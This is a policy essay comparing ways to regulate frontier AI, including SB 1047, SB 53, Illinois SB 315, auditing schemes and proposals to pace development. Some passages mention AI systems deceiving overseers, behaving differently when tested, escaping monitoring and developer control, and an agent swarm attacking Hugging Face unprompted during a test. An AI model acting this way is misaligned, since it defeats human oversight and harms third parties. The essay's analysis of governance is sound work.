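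Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentration makes systems fragile. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows.

A high threshold partly answers this objection, because few start-ups can afford to train a model large enough to reach it. A law with such a threshold would still affect companies that publish their weights, since they cannot control the copies. Leaving development free would not necessarily spread power, because the largest companies have advantages under any law, as Howard himself acknowledged.

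### California's SB 1047

These arguments were applied to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), introduced by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety plan that included tests. The bill would also have banned releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026, developers would have needed an independent audit every year. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the attorney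 general could also have held developers liable for harm caused by models they directly controlled.

The final text addressed some of its critics' objections. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and it limited the duty to shut a model down to copies under the developer's control. Companies that published their models' weights still had reason to object, because their duty of reasonable care extended to many copies that other people had altered.

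Leading researchers were divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on AI, supported the bill, while Howard, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. It passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the bill's reliance on model size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

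Only the complaint about deployment supports governing uses. If small models can be dangerous too, the remedy might be a law that covers more of development. Governor Newsom rejected one law on development, but he did not accept that development should be free of rules. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said that developers must adopt safety protocols. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, California's current law on large developers, which uses the same computation threshold as the bill he had rejected.

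### Slow adoption and resilience

Supporters of governing uses also expect AI to spread slowly enough for regulators to respond to problems as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a sudden technical advance would take decades to transform the economy, because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting them adopted are separate steps, and adoption requires people and organisations to change how they work. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and jobs around them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old and don't show how fast adoption is today.

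In the meantime, they would rely heavily on rules for particular sectors. Agencies that understand aviation or medical devices would hold AI to the standards they already enforce. This can work well. Cruise, which put self-driving cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Howard would also require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose the connection, and would have some connections checked in advance.

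Liability would fall mainly on people who misuse AI and on organisations that deploy it badly. Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who hosts a model, whether open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. A host can review hundreds of requests from one account, and so judge a customer's purpose much better than from a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody yet has a good way to divide liability for misuse. They think developers should bear some of the cost because they profit from the beneficial uses, but no legal tool exists to make them.

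The third part of the programme is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. This requires defences that work no matter who has the model. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Schools, hospitals and power companies can get help finding and fixing flaws in their software, and governments can pay people to report such flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI, which could fail completely after one theft or one discovery that made training cheap. Researchers with other concerns also support resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research institute RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that it should be central to any country's strategy for competing in AI.

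Narayanan and Kapoor support some rules on development, such as transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and protection for whistleblowers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that voluntary evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. They mainly object to what they call extraordinary interventions, which restrict an activity before anyone has shown that it does harm, put the burden on people who are not directly responsible, and bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the justification they would demand.

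### Three assumptions

The case for governing AI's uses and leaving its development free depends on the assumptions that capabilities spread slowly enough for the law to keep up, that harm comes through identifiable users, and that the state can police those users.

The argument from slow adoption is weakest against attacks, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede, because an attacker does not need to retrain staff or redesign a factory before doing harm. Here they rely on AI helping defenders at least as much as attackers. Their precedent is automated software for finding vulnerabilities, which has outperformed people for years. Anyone could download it, and defenders made it one of their main tools. But they also note that early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly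 defended.

Kapoor and Narayanan infer from the short lag between closed and open models that restrictions can delay the spread of capabilities only briefly. The same lag gives a hospital only a few months to prepare before open models catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming", and warn that if it does not improve, governments may be forced into harsher measures that work less well. A short delay in release could be valuable, but mainly if defenders used it to repair their systems. People who favour restrictions therefore need resilience too, and the disagreement is over whether the extra months justify the drawbacks of restricting models.

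The assumption about identifiable users becomes harder to defend as AI agents act more independently. In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects some agents to work for many people at once, some to follow instructions so vague that the agents represent nobody in particular, and some to go rogue. If neither the user nor the developer could have predicted what an agent did, it is unclear whom the law should punish. Other harms have no single source. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, the damage came from millions of phones and many apps together, and no regulator could have prevented it by examining one product.

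Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that organisations choose how much independence to give a system, and normally require it to succeed at small tasks first. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would not get a more important job. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that research might yet show the risk to be zero. Their reply is persuasive about clumsy systems, but less so about a system that behaves well in tests to gain more power later, though they regard such deception as an engineering problem that better AI will also help to detect.

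Leicht also objects that product rules do not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. Howard could answer that internal use is a use like any other. But then rules on use would have to apply inside AI companies before release, and development would no longer be free from regulation.

### When useful and dangerous abilities are the same

Leicht's broadest objection is that nobody can separate a model's useful abilities from its dangerous ones product by product. The general knowledge and skill at explaining that help a model tutor children also help it instruct criminals. Yet officials who regulate one kind of harm have little reason to consider benefits elsewhere. People who fight scams will ask for limits that reduce scams, biosecurity experts for limits on biology, and unions for job protections. Each request may be reasonable alone, but together they could burden AI more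 than a few rules on developers would. Leicht sees the beginnings of this in the EU's AI Act, which can apply general, risk-based and sector-specific requirements to the same system.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from much the same premise, since in their phishing example the useful skill is also identical to the dangerous one. They conclude that governments should leave the skill alone and strengthen whatever criminals might attack. Leicht concludes that governments should regulate what goes into AI, including the companies that build it and the control of computing power, and should accept some scams and lost jobs in exchange for progress. The choice between them depends on whether defences outside the model can handle the worst cases, because a bank can survive an occasional fraud but a single engineered pandemic could be a catastrophe.

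The Carnegie Endowment (2025) offers a version of Leicht's approach that would regulate large AI developers as companies, rather than setting rules for models or uses. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, and their risky products also change quickly. The proposal covers only frontier development, so governments could combine it with sector rules for everything else.

### When the user is a government

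A state can prosecute a fraudster, but it may not want to restrain its own army or police. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, where this problem is hardest.

International law could in principle restrain governments, and a rule against certain autonomous weapons would be purely a rule on use. Such rules have wide support. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2026. The following month, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says more than 100 states wanted binding law. But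 all 128 parties had to agree, and they agreed only to keep working on rules that may not be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attribute this outcome to American and Russian opposition. The need for unanimity thus allowed two of the states with the most to lose from a rule on use to weaken it.

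Domestic law has difficulties too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that Congress has limited ability to regulate the government's AI systems in advance, because agencies make so many choices in building and deploying them. A developer can try to set its own conditions. As The Next Web reported in October 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

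Courts have disagreed about whether the government may designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation under a different law, accepting the argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The company's attempt to limit a dangerous use became a reason for the government to distrust it. Rules on development would not automatically solve this problem, because the same governments would write them and could exempt their own projects.

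## The case for testing and auditing frontier developers

Supporters of testing and auditing want companies to keep building frontier models, but under public oversight. Outsiders would check how dangerous each new model is and how carefully its developer handles it. Under stronger proposals, a government could stop a release. Laws on fraud, hacking and medical devices would still apply to how people used the model.

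### The argument of 2023

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out the proposal that Jeremy Howard attacked. They did not think that the models then in use could cause a disaster, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. They saw three problems:

- Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and the developer may not notice them.
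- Once a model is widely available, it is hard to keep people from misusing it.
- Capabilities spread quickly, so people can get around any one company's safeguards.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to help create safety standards and to make developers report what they were building. Governments would also enforce the standards, perhaps by licensing the release of frontier models and even their development. Under the standards, a developer would assess a new model's risks, let outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide whether to release it freely, with safeguards, or not at all. It would repeat the assessment if someone discovered new capabilities after release.

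Since then, hacking has become the clearest example of a dangerous capability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that his company's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown "very real risks to cybersecurity". VandeHei and Allen report in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that unreleased Claude models later found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although it needs an impractical amount of computing power. The 2023 paper had listed cyberattacks among the likely dangers, but it was much harder to predict when these abilities would arrive and which model would have them.

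Misuse is hard to prevent even when a developer keeps the weights private, because users can trick hosted models into ignoring their safeguards. VandeHei and Allen also describe a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. This is an opinion, not a test result, but these employees work at the companies that would profit from a release.

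Capabilities have also spread quickly, mostly because other developers caught up and published their models' weights. Rules for the leading companies can therefore delay the danger only briefly unless they also cover the companies that catch up.

### From disclosure to mandatory tests

Amodei's essay explains why Anthropic did not ask for mandatory tests sooner. In 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law might have created much pointless work and missed the main risks. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei says that a fixed list of requirements can easily lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly matter, while some of the biggest risks are not on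 the list. A company can rewrite its policy when this happens, but changing a law takes much longer.

Anthropic therefore began by supporting transparency laws, under which companies disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use this evidence to write rules for specific dangers. By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence was strong enough to justify such rules.

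He now wants the United States to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, which cannot carry passengers until the agency certifies their design. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

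Amodei would loosen some rules on applications of AI. He expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs and worries that medical regulators will delay them, so he wants agencies to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. His position is close to the opposite of that held by supporters of governing uses, who would put most rules on applications and few on the model.

The comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers have had a century to learn how aircraft fail, whereas tests for loss of control are new, and a capable model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Unlike an airliner, a model can also endanger the public before release, if it escapes its developer's control or helps to build a more dangerous successor. Under Amodei's June proposal, models would be tested for some of these dangers, but the government could act on the results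 only by blocking deployment. By November, according to VandeHei and Allen, he was suggesting that Congress let the government block training too. They report that he also suggested embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a new model could help develop the next one.

Amodei thinks AI may soon be more like weapons-grade nuclear material than like aircraft. He would then want harsher rules, but he would not write them yet. Waiting assumes that governments will notice the change and have time to respond, although he complains in the same essay that Congress can take several years to act and that current policy is at least a year behind.

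### Regulating models, uses or companies

A law on frontier AI needs a trigger, the fact that decides whether the law applies. Amodei's trigger is a property of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues against this choice and proposes covering any company that spends enough on frontier research, whatever models it makes.

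They think a trigger based on training computation will go out of date. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which did much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models by reasoning for longer before it answered. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at these tasks but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, but a company could then avoid it by not looking for such abilities.

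Testing each model separately can miss some dangers. A company might let a foreign spy steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have one model that is a very capable agent with no knowledge of pathogens, and a weaker model with extensive knowledge of them. Both could pass their individual tests and still be dangerous when used together.

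Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject use as the main trigger for regulation. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to detect this, and they may be the ones it deceives. Rules on use can also burden far more people than rules on developers. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans or healthcare. It defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

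American law already requires regulators to approve each drug, which changes little after it leaves the factory. With banks, regulators supervise the company itself, because bad management can make its products risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing its models and a fault in one system can spread to others.

Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Small companies would know that they were exempt. Regulators would not have to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one, because covered companies would report on all their models at regular intervals, and again before any major decision likely to increase capabilities or risks. The duties could be light, such as publishing safety tests, or as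 heavy as the constant inspections at nuclear power plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between these options.

A company might try to stay under the limit by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few frontier developers the trick would be easy to spot. A more serious problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest investing heavily in society's defences, and argue that the leading companies would still need special oversight because new dangers are likely to appear there first.

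Spending is also an indirect measure of danger. A company with an efficient method could build a dangerous model for $900 million and stay under the law's $1 billion threshold. Spending is easy to count, but the sample law counts only research aimed at models with abilities comparable to typical human cognition, or better, and lawyers could argue for years about what that phrase means. A law could reduce these gaps by applying to any company that meets either a spending test or a computation test, though it would be less simple.

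### What the laws require at each stage

The laws that legislators have passed mix these approaches. Illinois's SB 315 copies the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53, and both put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The next table compares both laws with the EU's AI Act, using the state laws' texts in AGORA and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

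| Stage | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold | Follow a published safety plan, which must cover the security of unreleased weights | The same plan, from 2028 |
| Release | Evaluate the most capable models, including by simulated attack | Publish a report, with summaries of risk assessments, before or at release | The same report |
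| Internal use | Covered if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same summaries |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |

The laws start at different times. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the delay that the European Commission proposed that November was mainly for the Act's rules on high-risk systems. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act both take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York and California laws are similar. According to the law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), both rely on developers to assess and disclose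 their own risks, and Illinois adds independent verification.

The two state laws in the table cover some of what developers do with models inside the company. A large developer's plan must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Developers must also report some incidents that happen before release, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. But the company writes the plan and decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to use. In California, the company publishes its plan and release report, and sends its summaries on internal use confidentially to a state office. In the EU, developers send their disclosures directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

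From 2028, Illinois will also require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, though the company may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The company must then publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own plan. But they mainly check whether the company has obeyed the law and followed the plan, so a company that follows a weak plan could still pass.

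One clause of the Illinois statute comes close to licensing. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a yearly disclosure statement. However, the statement only has to list names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and far less for the largest developers.

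Neither California nor Illinois can block a model's release over poor test results. The European Commission has more power because it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider if it refuses.

No federal statute sets comparable duties. Amodei welcomed an executive order by President Trump as an incremental step, but the administration has called for the industry to police itself, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026) reported in October. September's White House accord is voluntary. For now the states are setting something like a national standard. Lawmakers quoted by Capitol News Illinois estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, and few developers could afford to leave those states.

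### The capture objection

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the agency meant to restrain it. Critics of frontier regulation use the phrase more broadly, to describe rules that favor the largest AI companies over everyone else.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, made this charge after Amodei appealed to Congress on 30 November 2026. In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen, Sacks wrote that tests, audits and reports are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if the lab sells a single family of models. He said such rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are now building. As an invented example, suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. This is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. A business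 with 20 small models might also have to pay for 20 sets of tests.

Sacks objects in particular to the threshold of 10^25 operations in a bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. He says this is about a hundredth of the computation used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups would cross a fixed threshold.

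Other critics worry more about who writes the rules. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business doesn't need to capture these regulations because it is their "father". Anthropic did help pass all three state laws, and it drafted the federal bill. Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, reports that the company's shares rose sharply on the day of Amodei's appeal. Investors may have expected the rules to help Anthropic, but a single day's rise is weak evidence of this because share prices move for many reasons.

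The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he points out that Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which gives Anthropic an advantage over its rivals. Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let an industry design its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggests that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

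Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators could stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators with the same skills earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply to work for the company they are checking. If they earn as much, the money may come from investors in that company. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed in scandal.

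These critics want very different policies. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was becoming "a panic", and he would leave safety largely to the developers. Karpf wants the state to take more control away from developers. He thinks the banking supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are effective only because the government requires them and can impose large fines. His argument counts against voluntary audits but supports mandatory ones if somebody other than the industry designs them.

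### Thresholds, auditors and limits on power

A well-chosen size threshold addresses much of Sacks's complaint about costs. In California, a developer with revenue of $500 million or less has only a few duties, such as publishing basic facts about a new frontier model, reporting serious incidents and avoiding misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A business that customises somebody else's model counts as a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. The state must review these definitions every year. A federal law could copy these provisions, or use Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test.

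But exempting small companies and small models leaves a gap in safety. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anybody can download and alter. Raising the threshold weakens the capture objection, but the law may then miss more of the dangerous models. Legislators could partly avoid this tradeoff by giving smaller developers a cheap requirement, such as a free government test of whether a model helps users make biological weapons, instead of the full set of audits.

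Licensed private auditors could also help because governments have few people who can test a frontier model and would find it hard to match the industry's pay. Under Amodei's scheme, the government would set the standards, inspect the auditors and presumably remove those that did poor work. Illinois bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but it lets the company choose its auditor, who may hope to be rehired the next year. It would be safer for the state to assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. Illinois already charges large developers for administering its law, so a levy would not be a big change.

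An audit system also needs protection from misuse by the government. An administration with the power to block a release could use it to punish a company it disliked or help one it favoured. This is a realistic worry after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Amodei would therefore let the government block a model only for the four named risks and in light of a third party's assessment, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A right to a quick appeal in court would also help.

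But if the limits are too tight, the government may never be able to use the power. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, calls Anthropic's bill "a bad joke". According to Politico's description, which Merchant quotes, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe on the same scale as in California's law. The word "imminent" could be a serious obstacle, because a test before release can show that a model could help with an attack but rarely that anyone is about to carry one out. California's law uses "foreseeable and material" instead. Using that wording in the federal bill would let the government act earlier, but it would also make it easier for a hostile administration to claim that a rival's model was dangerous.

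## The case for slowing frontier development

An audit can show that a new model is dangerous, but it does not give anyone more time to deal with the danger. Supporters of pacing want to create that time. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes pacing as controlling when developers in one country or worldwide build AI above a chosen level of capability. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published the proposal.

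The limit has to cover models that a company doesn't release. A developer could still use its best unreleased model to build a better one, so a rule about releases alone would hardly slow frontier development. Pacing differs from a halt because training continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

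Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, without being told to, while trying to score better on a cybersecurity test.

### Why no company slows down alone

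Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the AI companies to the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies would each get 6 points if both slowed down and 4 if both raced. If only one slowed down, it would get 1 and its rival 8. Each company then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the rival slows down, and 4 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and get 4, although both would prefer 6. A 4-point penalty for racing would make slowing down the better choice, which is one reason supporters of pacing want a government involved.

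Anthropic has made a similar argument about itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company, at second hand, as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building.

A company can instead promise to slow down if the others do. One leading developer, quoted in a Lawfare article, said it expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Even if every company made this promise, they would still need a way to check on each other and someone to organise the first step.

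Companies might also need legal permission to slow down together. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of American antitrust law may discourage even joint safety testing and information sharing. The Lawfare article describes a coordinated pause as the hardest case. Governments may therefore have to change or clarify the law before a joint slowdown can happen, even if every company wants one.

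### From July to November 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to the Axios article of 30 July. He also said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories the next day. Besides Amodei, they included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and senior staff at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted slowing down to be an option, because each company and country is under pressure not to do it alone, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

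In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI labs to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI*, 2026). Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk, who heads the rival developer SpaceX, both responded favourably. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported that Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but also warned against concentrating AI power in a few organisations.

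President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. Its commitments are voluntary, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and they cover how carefully a company works, not how fast. Basu summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

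By October, some people wanted to limit how capable AI could become. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reports that this was a main topic at The Curve, an annual meeting of AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders in Berkeley. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with proposals for a law, and OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence a few hours later.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

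The first essay sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both training methods and finished models. Amodei suggests METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for this role, and cites as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Without such evaluators, a company's rivals would have no good way to know whether it had kept a promise to slow down.

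The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei would keep American export controls on chips while talking to China, and he welcomed a White House agreement to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

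In the second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
3. Embedded evaluators must have access to the companies.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must provide for pacing the frontier.

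The first three strengthen the kind of oversight that supporters of testing and auditing already want. The fourth, which is more unusual, would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), who cites Reuters in *AI*, the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days.

The effect of such a wait depends on how quickly AI can build its successors. Suppose a company needs 60 days to build each model with the help of the last one. It could produce about six generations a year with no wait and between two and three with a 90-day wait. If AI cut the building time to ten days, the company could produce about 36 generations a year with no wait, but still fewer than four with the wait. The rule would therefore matter most if self-improvement became very fast, which is when people would have the most trouble keeping up.

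However, a wait limits the number of steps but not their size. A company that can take only four steps a year has a reason to make each one larger. It might also describe a major improvement as a small update to an old model, so the law would need a good definition of a new model.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts Amodei's theory that careful builders can make the risks very small and that a leading company can draw its rivals into a "race to the top" on safety. He argues that Anthropic also draws them into a race to superintelligence, and that even the best current safety practice is far from adequate. If he is right, evaluators could confirm that every company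 was following its procedures while the danger continued to grow.

### OpenAI's limits and the use of perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman, Greg Brockman and the company say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the statement's principles that these should be "evolving limits" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman explained that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and people's own abilities grow, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

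The principles give no number for any limit and name nobody to enforce it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as something AI labs would agree on among themselves. A threshold that a company could not pass without strong evidence of safety would be a real restriction, so Downes is a little harsh in thinking the proposal amounts to having no limits. But until someone decides where the thresholds are and what evidence is sufficient, a developer could accept both principles without changing what it does.

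OpenAI does suggest a way to measure progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose the probabilities it gave to three tokens that actually came next were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so on average the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

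perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th correct token. A lower score is better. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because a computer only has to store the information the model could not predict. Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training such a predictor on a vast amount of text, and that other techniques mainly make use of it.

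A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was not sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing AI development. But he thought it much better than training computation alone, because more efficient methods account for a large part of the acceleration in AI research. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

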